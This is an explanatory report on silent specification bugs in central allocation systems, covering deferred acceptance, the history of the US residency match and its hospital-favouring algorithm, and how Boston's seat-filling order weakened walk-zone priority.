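# Silent specification bugs in centralized allocation systems and how they were found

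## How central allocation works and where its specification can go wrong

In central allocation, one body collects all the applications for scarce places and assigns the places by a fixed procedure, using applicants' preferences, priorities or scores. Governments and professional bodies use it for school places, teaching posts, hospital training posts, visas, donor organs and social benefits. It has spread quickly in education. Neilson surveyed 149 countries in *The Rise of Coordinated Choice and Assignment Systems in Education Markets* and found that by 2023, 60 percent had at least one system in which applicants submit a list, an outside agency decides enrolment and each applicant gets a single offer. That number had almost doubled in ten years.

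Every central allocation system has a specification, an exact statement in a rule, formula or code of what the system should compute or optimize. When a system has a silent specification bug, the software runs without errors and its output looks valid, but what it computes doesn't match the documented aim. Researchers, auditors and courts have found such bugs in several countries, sometimes after years of normal operation. Developers of AI models face a related problem because they must also turn an aim into something a computer can optimize.

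### Why allocate centrally, and what goes in

*College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley 2013, first published in 1962) is the classic account of what goes wrong without a central procedure. A college must make more offers than it has places, because some applicants will decline. It has to guess how many more to make without knowing where else its applicants have applied, how they rank the colleges, or which other colleges will admit them. Applicants have to guess too. Someone with an offer from one college and a place on the waiting list of a better one must either accept the offer or risk losing it by waiting. *Research lessons for practical school choice policy*, published by Microeconomic Insights, describes the resulting congestion in school systems, where some pupils hold several offers while places at desirable schools stay empty.

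A central body removes the guesswork by collecting everyone's list first. It then needs each school's capacity and a priority, which is a ranking used to choose among applicants when a school has too many. According to Neilson, primary schools mostly give priority to siblings and to children who live nearby, while secondary schools and universities mostly go by grades and test scores. Some systems add a reserve, a set of places for which members of a named group come first. In China, for instance, high schools set aside places for particular middle schools, and *Verifiable affirmative action in school admissions* (2025) explains that pupils compete for those places only against others from their own middle school. A rule with reserves must also specify whether reserved or open places fill first, because the order can change who gets in.

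Priorities often leave large groups tied, and lottery numbers break the ties. New York City Public Schools' *Random Numbers in Admissions* gives the example of a school with 15 places and 20 applicants, ten of them from Brooklyn. Brooklyn applicants form the first priority group, so all ten get in whatever their lottery numbers. The lottery decides which of the other ten applicants get the remaining five places.

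### Deferred acceptance on a small case

Gale and Shapley proposed deferred acceptance for this problem. One side makes proposals, and the other tentatively holds the best ones it has received until no proposals remain. For example, an invented town has three applicants and three schools, North, South and East, with one place each.

| Applicant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
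| Ana | North | South | East |
| Ben | North | East | South |
| Caro | South | North | East |

| School | Highest priority | Next | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Caro | Ben | Ana |
| South | Ana | Caro | Ben |
| East | Ana | Ben | Caro |

The applicants propose, and the procedure takes four rounds:

1. Ana and Ben apply to North, and Caro applies to South. Ben has priority over Ana at North, so North holds Ben and rejects Ana. South holds Caro.
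2. Ana applies to South, her second choice. She has priority over Caro there, so South now holds Ana and rejects Caro.
3. Caro applies to North, where she has priority over Ben. Ben loses the place that North had been holding for him since the first round.
4. Ben applies to East, which is empty. Nobody is left without a school, and the provisional places become final.

The algorithm assigns Ana to South, Ben to East and Caro to North. All three get their second choice, which may look like a poor result.

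The procedure's merit is that it produces a stable match, meaning that no applicant and school would both prefer each other to what they have. Ben would rather be at North, but North has Caro, who outranks him. Ana also wants North but ranks below Caro there. Caro wants South, where Ana outranks her. Gale and Shapley proved that this holds in general. Anyone who prefers some school to their final place must have applied there earlier and lost to someone with higher priority. Schools replace an applicant only with one of higher priority, so whoever holds the place at the end also outranks the rejected applicant.

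Ana and Caro could still both get their first choices by swapping, and Ben would be no worse off. But the swap would break stability, because Ben prefers North to East and outranks Ana at North. A town that adopts deferred acceptance has decided that Ben's priority matters more than giving Ana and Caro their first choices, which is a decision about aims that the town has to make itself.

Which side proposes is another such choice. When applicants propose, each of them does at least as well as in any other stable match, and the same is true for schools when they propose. In the small town, both versions give the same result because only one stable match exists. In Gale and Shapley's example with three people on each side, everyone on the proposing side gets their first choice and everyone on the other side gets their last.

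### Why honesty is safe, and when it stops being safe

A procedure is strategy-proof if no applicant can gain by misreporting preferences. Immediate acceptance, also known as the Boston mechanism, lacks this property because schools make final admissions in each round. In the same town, North takes Ben, South takes Caro, and Ana ends up at East because South, her second choice, is already full. If she had ranked South first, she would have got the place instead of Caro. Immediate acceptance is nevertheless common. Neilson found it in 50 percent of the countries with coordinated primary admissions, and deferred acceptance in 17 percent.

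Under applicant-proposing deferred acceptance, Ana has no such move. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) gives a way to check this. The method first leaves Ana out and has the schools propose to Ben and Caro, which puts Ben at North and Caro at South and leaves East empty. Ana's "menu" consists of the schools that would take her over what they now have. These are South, where she outranks Caro, and East, which is empty, but not North. She gets the school on her menu that she ranks highest, which is South. Her own list doesn't affect the menu, so a false list can't get her a better school.

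The guarantee depends on details that are easy to change without noticing. Suppose the town let each family name only one school. Ana would get no school if she honestly named North, but she would get South if she named that instead. *Credibility in School Choice* (Sirguiado and Xie, 2026) cites a figure that more than 80 percent of centralized systems in primary and secondary education limit the length of the list. An administrator who shortens the form to save parents trouble may remove the guarantee for which the town chose the procedure.

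### From aim to outcome: three gaps

An allocation starts with an aim, which someone turns into a written rule, which someone else turns into code, which produces an outcome. Alongside runs a public description, the leaflet or web page from which applicants learn what to do. A fault can enter at three points, and an invented example of each will do:

- The rule does not serve the aim. A town wants siblings to attend school together, and its rule gives priority to any child with a sibling at the school on application day, including siblings who will leave before the younger child arrives.
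- The code does not follow the rule. The rule admits the lowest lottery number first, and the program sorts the numbers as text, which puts 10 ahead of 2.
- The public description matches neither. The guide for parents advises them to list schools in their true order, while both rule and code use immediate acceptance.

Finding all three requires more than one check. A programmer who compares the code with the rule line by line would catch the sorting error but miss the problem with the sibling rule, because the code implements that rule faithfully. *Four Conceptions of Instruction Sequence Faults* (2012) draws this distinction for software in general: a fault in the requirements is a fault of the software but not of the program.

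In *Gale-Shapley Verified*, Nipkow used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to show that an implementation of deferred acceptance always produces the stable match that is best for the proposing side. The proof ensures that the code follows the rule for the textbook problem, in which the two groups are the same size and everyone ranks everyone in the other group. School systems add ties, short preference lists and reserved seats, and each addition would need its own proof. Even this kind of proof, the strictest check available, can't show whether a town should want a stable match.

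Wrong data is a separate problem from a specification bug, although the damage can look the same. Priorities depend on facts that applicants report, such as an address or a family's income, and some of these reports are false. *Selective Verification of Priority Claims in School Choice* (Bansal, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) shows that one false claim can also affect who gets into another school. Suppose two applicants compete for the only place at one school, and a third has applied only to another. If the first school accepts a false claim, the wrong applicant gets in, the rightful one ends up with no place, and the third keeps a place they would have lost in a correct run. In this case the system has applied its rules correctly to false facts. If the program had misread a true address instead, the fault would be a mismatch between the rule and the code.

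### Why nobody notices

Most software failures are easy to notice. If an admissions website crashes on deadline day, thousands of people notice within minutes. Research on software testing separates crash bugs, which stop a program or raise an error message, from silent bugs, which "lead to incorrect program behavior without crashing or raising errors" (*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, 2026). In a survey of developers for *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), 72.8 percent considered silent bugs the more problematic kind.

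Such faults are particularly hard to notice in allocation systems, because a wrong allocation has the same form as a right one. Suppose that the town's program drops the first line of Ben's list while loading it. The program then sends Ben straight to East, Ana gets North, Caro gets South, and the procedure stops after one round with every place full and every child placed. The program's records show that all three received their first choice, whereas a correct run gives all three their second. A test for stability on the loaded lists would pass. Ben outranks Ana at North and has seen her admitted over him, but he has no reason to complain, since a correct run would also have sent him to East. The error would come to light only if someone compared the loaded lists with the ones the families filed.

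A fault that harms an applicant can produce results that look just as good. If the programmer had coded immediate acceptance by mistake, Ben and Caro would get their first choices and Ana would drop from her second to her third. The share of applicants with their first choice, which education departments like to publish, would rise from zero to two thirds. Ana could prove that something was wrong only if she knew she ranked above Caro at South.

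Applicants rarely know that much. Sirguiado and Xie have the impression that most real systems are closer to showing applicants only their own result than the whole assignment. For deferred acceptance, Grigoryan and Möller prove in *Auditability in School Choice* that some departures from the rule can't be detected unless all the applicants pool their lists and scores.

Greater openness lets families check only the parts of the system that are disclosed. New York City lets families see their lottery number and publishes the Python code that generates it. According to the city's guidance, a family can learn little from its number alone. A child who is 75th among 100 applicants to a program may effectively be 45th, because 30 of those ahead have matched to schools they prefer. The published code covers only the drawing of the number, so a family with both the number and the code still cannot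 check whether the match used the number correctly.

### Telling a bug from an unpopular policy

In this report, an allocation system has a bug if its output contradicts a documented aim. People who lose a place often say that the system is broken, and sometimes they mean only that they dislike its rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes the ordinary usage in computing, where a program contains a bug when it is not correct with respect to its specification. This report extends that usage to the aim behind the specification, because otherwise a rule that defeats its own purpose could never count as faulty.

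Under this test, whether Ana and Caro's missed swap is a bug depends on the town's policy and can't be determined from the output alone. If the policy requires that no child lose a place to someone with lower priority, the three second choices are correct. If it requires that no two families could both gain by exchanging places, the same output is a bug, and the error is in the choice of rule.

In practice the test is often hard to apply, first because the aim may not be written down. *Four Conceptions of Instruction Sequence Faults* holds that program faults cannot exist without a specification, but that people quite often leave the specification implicit. Sometimes outsiders cannot even establish the rule. For 61 percent of the countries with coordinated primary admissions, Neilson could not classify the procedure in at least one system, either because the available descriptions were inadequate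 or because the procedure was a hybrid that fitted no category. The figures for secondary and higher education were 47 and 46 percent.

Vague and conflicting aims cause more trouble. Almost no output contradicts a promise of "fair access". A policy that promises both neighbourhood schools and social mixing may contradict one of those aims whatever it does, and the officials who wrote it may have known that. Aims also change after the fact. One speaker in the dialogue *Miscomputation in software* (2017) says that a specification has to evolve as unexpected situations arise. That is reasonable, but it also lets an embarrassed agency claim that it intended the surprising result all along. An aim written down before the allocation is therefore much better evidence than one that first appears in a press statement afterwards.

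Some disagreement would remain even with good documents. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's not a Bug, It's a Feature*, reviewed more than 7,000 reports in the bug databases of five open-source projects and judged 33.8 percent of them to be misclassified. Many of these concerned new features or documentation changes rather than defects in the code, even though software developers have good reason to keep these categories apart. Claims about public allocation systems, where the word "bug" carries blame, probably deserve at least as much caution as these reports.

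### What a record of discovered faults leaves out

Any collection of silent bugs includes only the ones that somebody found. The number of known cases is roughly the number of faults multiplied by the chance that a fault is found, and nobody knows either figure. Ten known cases would be expected from twelve faults that each had a five-in-six chance of discovery, but also from a thousand faults that each had a one-in-a-hundred chance. We therefore can't use the known cases to estimate the rate of faults per system, and a short list of cases is no evidence that undetected faults are rare.

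Two cases suggest that faults can stay hidden for a long time even where people are looking. While verifying deferred acceptance, Nipkow accidentally found a small defect in a proof rule in a well-known textbook on program verification. It had gone unnoticed for 30 years, even though the book's readers study how to prove programs correct. Sirguiado and Xie cite an official in Huaihua, China, who arranged for more than 200 ineligible pupils to enter public primary schools between 2017 and 2020. This was corruption rather than a bug, but the allocation still departed from the rules for several years.

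The known cases are also a biased sample. Complaints reveal faults that one person can recognise in one result, such as a place at a school on the wrong side of the city. Researchers find faults in systems whose owners share their data, and courts find them where someone could afford to sue. A fault that slightly worsens the chances of thousands of people, none of whom can see it in their own case, is much less likely to be documented.

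The average delay between a fault's introduction and its discovery, when calculated from known cases, will tend to be too short because it leaves out faults that haven't been found yet. For example, among faults introduced five years ago, today's record can include only those found within five years, not those that will take twenty.

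## Residency matching: faults shown by analysing the procedure

Since 1952, new doctors in the United States have got their first hospital posts through a central allocation, now run by the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP). In 1951, medical students found a fault in the original procedure by reading it, and got it replaced before its first real use. The replacement placed doctors for 46 years under an inaccurate description of whom it favoured, and readers of the rules also discovered this error. A third problem, with married couples, became apparent when the couples stopped taking part.

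*The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents* (Roth, 1984) traces the match to a race among hospitals. Each wanted to hire slightly before its competitors, and by 1944 they were making appointments two years before the job began. Medical schools ended the race in 1945 by withholding transcripts and references until an agreed date. Students and hospitals then disagreed over the deadlines for answering offers, because students wanted time to wait for a better one and hospitals wanted quick replies. Students had ten days to decide in 1945, but by 1949 the American Hospital Association was rejecting even twelve hours as too long.

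### The trial procedure and the price of ambition

In 1950 F. J. Mullin, dean of students at the University of Chicago's medical school, proposed a clearinghouse. The medical associations tested it during the 1950–51 season. Students and hospitals submitted rankings as they would for a real match, but nobody got a job through it. Based on this trial, the associations adopted the procedure for the following year.

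Students ranked hospitals one by one, while hospitals sorted their applicants into groups. A hospital gave rank 1 to as many students as it had places, rank 2 to an equally large second group, ranks 3 and 4 to students it wanted less, and rank 5 to those it would not take. The procedure then went through the pairs of ranks in a fixed order, and every match it made was final:

1. students and hospitals that had ranked each other first;
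2. students' first choices with hospitals' second groups;
3. students' second choices with hospitals' first groups;
4. students' second choices with hospitals' second groups, and so on down the lists.

Roth's *The Origins, History, and Design of the Resident Match* (2003) says this order was apparently meant to help students. Where the two sides' preferences conflicted, a student's first choice was considered before a hospital's.

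An invented example with one place per hospital shows how the order could hurt a student instead.

| Student | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | City | Lakeside | Valley |
| Emil | Lakeside | Valley | City |
| Finn | City | Valley | Lakeside |

| Hospital | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Finn | Emil | Dora |
| Lakeside | Dora | Emil | Finn |
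| Valley | Emil | Dora | Finn |

Step 1 matches Finn with City. Step 2 matches Emil with Lakeside, because he ranked it first and it ranked him second. Dora would have been considered for Lakeside in step 3, but it is already full, so she ends up at Valley, her last choice. Lakeside had ranked her first, so she would have got the place in step 1 if she had ranked it first too. Instead, she lost a safe place by ranking City first, although City was never going to take her.

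The students called this being penalized for taking a "flyer". The trial run was unlikely to expose it, because a completed assignment shows only that Dora is at Valley. Finding out that she could have been at Lakeside requires a second run with a different list.

Hardy Hendren, a student in his last year at Harvard Medical School, saw the problem when the organizers announced the plan in mid-October 1951. He and his fellow students formed a national committee and proposed a different procedure, which became known as the Boston Pool Plan. They won in less than a month, according to the account Hendren later wrote with Don Nakayama, excerpted in Market Designer's *Hardy Hendren and the resident match* (2017).

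The Boston Pool Plan makes its matches tentative. It looks only for students who are currently in a hospital's top group, starting with those who ranked that hospital first, then those who ranked it second, and so on. When it finds one, it tentatively matches her to the hospital and removes her from the lists of all the hospitals she likes less. Students below her on those lists move up, and the search starts again. She stays on the list of every hospital she prefers to her tentative place, so she can still move to one of them.

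In the example, the plan first tentatively assigns Finn to City. No other student is at the top of their first-choice hospital's list, so the plan moves on to second choices. It tentatively assigns Dora to Lakeside and Emil to Valley, since each is at the top of that hospital's list. These assignments don't change, so Dora gets her safe place even though she ranked City first.

### Would the trial procedure have lasted?

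The trial procedure had another defect, which the students didn't mention in their objection but the Boston Pool Plan also fixed. Dora and Lakeside would both rather have each other than what they got, so the result isn't a stable match. Both have a reason to make a private arrangement. Roth argues that if a voluntary clearinghouse keeps giving participants such reasons, they will eventually leave.

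The best evidence for this comes from Britain. In the 1960s British hospitals also began appointing new doctors earlier and earlier, and each region of the National Health Service set up its own clearinghouse. Several regions chose procedures very similar to the American trial procedure. Roth reports that these all failed and the regions abandoned them after applicants and hospitals learned to get round them. Regions whose procedures produced stable matches kept them. Roth and Peranson (1997), in *The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm*, write more cautiously that the unstable procedures "mostly failed". Both statements can be true if an unstable procedure of another type survived somewhere, which would mean that instability makes failure likely but not certain.

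This is a good natural experiment because the regions were filling the same kind of job in the same health service at about the same time. But there were only a handful of regions, and they chose their own procedures, so a region whose administrators chose well may also have been better run in other ways. Breaking an agreement may also have worse consequences in a small region, where everyone knows everyone, than in a large one. And a procedure like the trial one gives Dora a reason to make a private deal outside the clearinghouse and a reason to submit a false list, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these made it fail. I still think Roth is probably right that the American match wouldn't have lasted fifty years with its original procedure, though the British regions alone don't prove it.

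### Whose best match?

The Boston Pool Plan was introduced after the announcements had gone out. The organizers thought the change too minor to publicize in detail, and few people learned exactly how the new procedure worked.

The match seemed to work very well in its first year, but there were nearly two positions for every student, so almost any sensible procedure would have pleased the students. Roth reports that 5,681 students took part and hospitals offered 10,414 positions. The match placed 98 percent of the students, 84 percent of them in their first choice. Harvard's medical dean called that year's placement the "most successful yet" in The Harvard Crimson's *New 'Clearing House' Plan Locates '52 Medics in Hospitals of Choice*.

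The Boston Pool Plan is equivalent to deferred acceptance with the hospitals proposing, so it gives students the worst result they could get from any stable match. The match nevertheless acquired a reputation for putting students first. Nakayama and Hendren still wrote in 2017, incorrectly, that the 1951 campaign had established an ethic of favouring students' preferences "at every step of the process". The organizers also wrongly told participants that nobody could do better than to rank their true preferences.

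The smallest case has two students and two hospitals with one place each. Student 1 prefers hospital A and student 2 prefers hospital B, but A prefers student 2 and B prefers student 1. If the hospitals propose, each student receives one offer and holds it, so both hospitals get their first choice. If the students propose, both students get their first choice. Both outcomes are stable because in each, one side has its first choices and wouldn't move.

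The same case disproves the claim about honesty. In *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, Roth (2007) has the hospitals propose and student 1 list only hospital A. She rejects B's offer, so B makes an offer to student 2, who prefers B and gives up A's offer. Hospital A then makes an offer to student 1, who gets her first choice instead of her second because she left an acceptable hospital off her list.

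Roth's 1984 paper proves that the bias holds in general. A student is achievable for a hospital if at least one stable match puts her there. Suppose the Boston Pool Plan is about to remove an achievable student from a hospital's list for the first time. It does this only because she has a tentative place at a second hospital, which she prefers. The second hospital has her in its top group and has so far lost no achievable student from its own list. In any stable match that sent her to the first hospital, the second would therefore have a student it likes less, or an empty place. She and the second hospital would then both want to switch, so the match would not be stable, which contradicts the assumption that she is achievable for the first hospital. Hospitals therefore never lose an achievable student, and every hospital ends up with its best achievable group, while students get their lowest-ranked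 achievable hospital.

Roth also found that the students of 1951 had got much of what they asked for. Under the Boston Pool Plan, no student can gain by misstating her first choice, so she can safely rank a long shot first. She may still have an incentive to misreport her lower choices.

### Finding the bias and getting it fixed

The mathematician David Gale, co-author of the 1962 paper on stable matches, is the first person known to have raised the matter with the organizers. A physician who heard him lecture told him about the match, and he sent the organizers a copy of the paper. Roth dates this to 1976, while the Sheriff of Sodium's *The Match, Part 3* (2020), a history on a blog sharply critical of the NRMP, dates it to 1975. Elliott Peranson, the match's mathematical consultant, confirmed in reply that the procedure produced the best result for the hospitals. His reply came more than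 twenty years after the first match, and the letter became public only in 2007.

Kevin Jon Williams reached the same conclusion independently. He was a medical student at Johns Hopkins who planned to enter the match with his wife and wanted to check the organizers' assurances. Their directory contained a worked example with eight students and four hospitals, and he reran it with the students proposing instead of the hospitals. The Sheriff of Sodium's *1979 NRMP Matching Example* repeats the exercise. Two of the eight students get their first choice and two get their last when the hospitals propose, whereas all eight get their first or second when the students propose. Williams and two co-authors published their criticism in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1981. According to The Sheriff of Sodium, the NRMP responded by removing the example and the detailed description of the algorithm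 from its materials for students.

The arguments in defence of the procedure were weak. Two physicians wrote to the journal that a match favouring students would draw even more doctors away from the inner-city and rural hospitals that already struggled to recruit. Roth proved that this can't happen in a match where all preferences are strict and there are no couples or other linked positions. Every stable match then fills the same positions with the same set of students, and the choice between them affects only who goes where. *From the President*, a later analysis of the 1986 match, found no support for the complaint that hospitals got their preferred residents more often than students got their preferred hospitals. But that comparison can't show whether students lost out, because they could get their first choices more often than hospitals do and still do worse than they would in another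 stable match. Finding out required running both versions of the procedure on the same lists, which only the NRMP had.

Williams called for a change again in *Academic Medicine* in 1995, and this time student organizations and Ralph Nader's Public Citizen joined him. Williams (2019) recalls in *Mathematical clarity versus an entrenched, out-of-touch bureaucracy* that many residency program directors also wanted the change. The NRMP's board commissioned Roth to design a procedure in which applicants propose and to compare it with the old one. The board voted for the new procedure in May 1997, and the NRMP first used it in March 1998.

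### Couples

Meanwhile, the match had been losing married couples. In its early years, over 95 percent of eligible students and hospitals took part voluntarily. Participation began to decline in the 1970s, and in 1973 Armand Checker attributed this partly to couples who preferred to negotiate with hospitals directly.

Roth took these departures as evidence that the match was producing unstable results for couples, meaning that a couple and two hospitals could all do better by making their own arrangements. This happened because, until 1983, each spouse submitted a separate list and the couple named one of them as the partner with priority. They had no way to say that they preferred two mediocre jobs in the same city to two excellent ones a thousand miles apart. The program could therefore process both lists correctly and still produce a pair of jobs that neither spouse wanted.

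In 1983 the NRMP let couples rank pairs of jobs. This was an improvement, but Roth proved that it also meant a stable match might not exist. He did so by checking all 24 possible assignments in an example with two couples and four hospitals. The same problem arises in a smaller, invented example. Gita and Hugo are a couple who will accept only Gita at hospital A and Hugo at hospital B. Ivo is single and prefers A to B. Each hospital has one place. A prefers Gita to Ivo, while B prefers Ivo to Hugo.

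- If the couple get their two jobs, Ivo is unemployed and B would rather have him than Hugo.
- If Ivo takes B, the couple drop out, A is empty, and Ivo wants to move there.
- If Ivo takes A, B is empty, and the couple can offer A someone it prefers and fill B as well.

That brings us back to the start. Leaving everyone without a job isn't stable either, since any of them could then fill an empty place. No stable match exists here, so no algorithm can find one.

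In practice this hasn't caused a breakdown. Roth and Peranson's *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (1999) reports that the NRMP had found a stable match every year since at least the mid-1970s, although about 4 percent of applicants in the years studied took part as couples. That record is reassuring, but the theorem that guarantees a stable match covers only markets without couples.

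### A real error with a small effect

To see how much the bias had mattered, Roth and Peranson (1999) ran both the old procedure and the new one on the lists that applicants and hospitals had submitted in five years.

| Year | Applicants | Placed differently | Better off with applicants proposing | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20,071 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 1993 | 20,916 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 1994 | 22,353 | 20 | 11 | 9 |
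| 1995 | 22,937 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 1996 | 24,749 | 21 | 12 | 9 |

Over the five years, switching from hospitals proposing to applicants proposing affects 91 people out of about 111,000, or fewer than one in a thousand. More than half of them move by a single place on their list. Some do worse, although the switch was meant to help applicants. This can't happen in a simple match, but it can when jobs are linked. For example, an applicant who moves up to a better second-year post may also need a first-year post, and so push somebody else out. Because of such links, even the order in which the program processes applicants can change the result. In most tests the order changed nothing or moved two people, but in the 1995 data some orders moved twelve, nearly as many as the switch to applicants proposing.

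These figures could understate the bias. If clever applicants had already been shortening their lists to beat the old procedure, both procedures would give them the same job and the bias would disappear from the data. Roth and Peranson checked this with simulated markets in which they knew everyone's true preferences. With more than 10,000 applicants who each rank 15 hospitals at random, the two procedures again treat fewer than one in a thousand differently. The share is this small because the lists are short. If everyone could interview everywhere, it would grow with the size of the market. In real markets, hospitals also tend to like the same applicants and applicants the same hospitals, which leaves even less room for different stable matches. I find this convincing for the years they studied, but it is weaker evidence about earlier decades, for which nobody has published a similar comparison.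 If 13 applicants a year lost out, as in these data, the total over 46 matches would be about 600, but that is a guess.

The researchers who measured this were not fully independent. Peranson had worked on the old procedure for two decades and had defended it in print in 1995, and the NRMP paid for part of the research. However, the separate match for ophthalmology ran its own comparison after the 1995 article and also found that few applicants lost out.

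I think the critics' complaint was justified. They were right about the direction of the bias, and the NRMP's description of it was wrong whatever its size, but they couldn't work out the size from the rules. The example in the NRMP's directory, in which changing the proposing side transforms the students' results, turned out to be a very poor guide to the real market. The NRMP could have settled the matter with a few computer runs at any time after Gale's letter, but it waited some twenty years. By then many students believed that the match worked against them and were discussing how to game it. For nearly all of them this would have been a mistake, because an applicant who cuts her list too short can end up without a job.

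A fault that affects few people can still do them serious harm. During the debate, many argued that it may matter little to a hospital whether it gets its seventh or seventeenth candidate, but it certainly matters to a young doctor whether she lives in Seattle or Miami. Roth and Peranson report that this argument contributed to the board's decision.

Whether the old procedure itself had a bug depends on which documented aim is used to judge it. The organizers had also said that the match should reproduce the result of an orderly free market, in which hospitals make the offers. The procedure met that aim, so by that standard the fault was in what students read about it. But it had never met the aim of putting students first. Nobody had to choose between the two aims while everyone believed that the match achieved both.

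The match still uses Roth and Peranson's applicant-proposing algorithm, and in 2026 it filled 93.5 percent of 44,344 positions from the lists of 48,050 applicants (NRMP, 2026).

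## School seats and reserved places: faults shown by theory and replayed data

Roth and Peranson reran the residency match under two procedures and found almost no difference. The same method showed a large difference in Boston. The city had promised neighbourhood children priority for half the seats at every school, but its program filled the seats in an order that cancelled nearly all of that priority. Similar faults affected police recruitment in India and skilled-worker visas in the United States.

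### Boston's compromise

In 1999 Boston stopped using race and ethnicity to place children in schools. Many residents wanted to return to neighbourhood schools, while others wanted families to be able to choose schools further away. Until then, children in a school's walk zone, the area around it, had priority for all of its seats. The school committee cut this to half the seats, which the superintendent hoped would satisfy both factions. The committee, quoted in *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2013), said that priority for every seat would limit the choices of families who had no school nearby or wanted one elsewhere, but that the policy also had to recognise families who wanted a school in their walk zone.

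A child who lists a school competes for both kinds of seat there, so the program needs a rule for which kind to try first. Boston's program tried the walk-zone seats first, unless the child lived outside the zone and had a sibling at the school, in which case it tried the open seats first. The 1999 policy text that Dur and colleagues quote doesn't mention an order, and they report that it had never come up in a policy discussion.

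Two reviews of the system left the half-and-half split unchanged. In 2003 the city consulted residents on six proposals for new zones. In 2005 it replaced immediate acceptance with deferred acceptance, a change that two of the four researchers, Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez, wrote about at the time.

### What the order does

Suppose a school has 100 seats, 50 of them reserved for neighbours. Half of its 200 applicants are neighbours. Each child draws one lottery number from 1 to 200, which counts for both kinds of seat, and low numbers win. In a typical draw, about half of the children in any range of numbers are neighbours.

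- **No priority:** Numbers 1 to 100 get in, and about 50 of them are neighbours.
- **Reserved seats first:** The 50 luckiest neighbours, with numbers up to about 100, take the reserved seats. The neighbours still waiting have numbers above 100, so the open seats go to the 50 or so children from elsewhere with numbers below that. About 50 neighbours get in, as if there were no priority.
- **Open seats first:** Numbers 1 to 50 take the open seats, and about 25 of them are neighbours. The next 50 neighbours take the reserved seats, which makes about 75 in all.

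Filling the reserved seats first gives them mostly to neighbours who would have got in anyway. The remaining neighbours have the worst lottery numbers in their group, and children from elsewhere outnumber them two to one. A fresh lottery for the open seats would fix the bad numbers, but the remaining neighbours would still be outnumbered. They would win about a third of the open seats, bringing the total for all neighbours to about 67 seats.

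Filling the reserved seats first therefore makes the reserve a minimum, which helps neighbours only if they would otherwise have got fewer than 50 seats. With 80 neighbours and 120 others, for example, about 40 neighbours would get in without any priority, 50 if the reserved seats are filled first and 70 if the open seats are filled first.

Dur and colleagues prove a general version of this. Swapping a reserved seat with an open seat that comes later in the order can increase the number of neighbours a school admits but can't reduce it. The same is true of turning an open seat into a reserved one. Changing the order can therefore change the strength of the priority, just as changing the size of the reserve can.

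An example with two seats, one open to everyone and one reserved for neighbourhood children, shows why. If the child with the best lottery number lives outside the neighbourhood, she gets the open seat under either order, and the neighbour with the best number gets the reserved one. The order matters when a neighbour has the best number. If the reserved seat is filled first, he takes it, and the open seat goes to the child with the next-best number, who may or may not be a neighbour. If the open seat is filled first, he takes that one, and the reserved seat goes to a second neighbour.

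The theorem covers only the school that makes the change, not the whole city. Dur and colleagues construct a case with four schools and eight children in which one school starts filling its open seat first. That school gains a neighbour and turns away a child from elsewhere. The rejected child takes a seat at a second school from one of that school's neighbours, who in turn displaces a neighbour at a third. The number of children attending a school in their own walk zone falls from six to five. Theory could show that Boston's order weakened the priority at each school, but measuring the effect on the whole city required data.

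### Replaying four years of admissions

The researchers obtained the lists that families had submitted from 2009 to 2012. They first tried to reproduce the city's real assignments and matched 98 percent of them. The rest differed because the researchers didn't have each school's exact capacity and had to reconstruct it from the results. They then reran the admissions under other rules with the same lists and lottery numbers. The table gives the share of applicants placed at a school in their walk zone.

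| Rule | Kindergarten at age four | Kindergarten at age five | Grade 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No walk-zone priority | 46.2% | 47.2% | 39.1% |
| Half reserved, reserved seats first | 46.6% | 47.6% | 39.6% |
| Half reserved, Boston's actual order | 47.2% | 48.5% | 39.7% |
| Half reserved, alternating seats | 49.0% | 49.6% | 40.3% |
| Half reserved, open seats in the middle | 50.7% | 50.4% | 41.6% |
| Half reserved, open seats first | 54.8% | 54.5% | 43.2% |
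| Priority at every seat | 57.4% | 56.5% | 44.5% |

Boston's assignments were close to what they would have been with no neighbourhood priority. Removing the priority would have changed the assignments of only 3 percent of the four-year-olds, whereas applying it to every seat would have changed those of 19 percent. Over the four years, filling the open seats first would have put about 1,400 more of the nearly 25,000 applicants in walk-zone schools. The researchers estimated that the city was in effect reserving 5 to 10 percent of its seats rather than 50.

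Alternating between the two kinds of seat recovers little of the lost priority, because the first few reserved seats go to the neighbours with the best lottery numbers and the remaining neighbours are again at a disadvantage. In the example with 100 seats, alternating still admits only about 50 neighbours. Filling half the reserved seats, then all the open ones, then the remaining reserved seats admits 62 or 63, midway between the two extremes. This order also came out midway in the replay for four-year-olds.

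The example exaggerates the role of lottery numbers. A separate lottery for the open seats raises the share of four-year-olds in walk-zone schools only from 46.6 to 48.4 percent. In the real data, the neighbours' main problem seems to have been that they were outnumbered.

The usual statistics would not have revealed any of this, because 43 or 44 percent of the four-year-olds got their first choice under every rule the researchers tried. The order mainly changed which children got the popular seats.

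A replay assumes that families would have submitted the same lists under another rule. This is safer to assume in Boston than in most cities, because Boston's procedure was strategy-proof, with no limit on the length of lists, and the city told parents to rank schools in their true order. But even honest lists could have changed. Under an open-first order, some parents might not have listed a distant school where their child now had little chance. Others might have moved into a good school's walk zone, or kept a child in the public system instead of paying for a private school. The old lists can't show how many families would have made these choices.

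The replays also leave out what happened to children without a seat after the first round. These were about a quarter of the four-year-olds, and the city placed them later through an informal process. The replays cover only four years under deferred acceptance, so the effect of the order between 1999 and 2005, when Boston still used immediate acceptance, remains unmeasured.

### How the city responded

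In January 2012 Mayor Thomas Menino complained that a dozen children on one street might attend a dozen different schools, and he promised a system that put nearby children first. That autumn the school department proposed five plans, all of which gave families fewer schools to choose from. The mayor's complaint puzzled many people, because neighbours already had priority for half the seats and could compete for the rest. A few supporters of neighbourhood schools were convinced something was wrong but couldn't say what.

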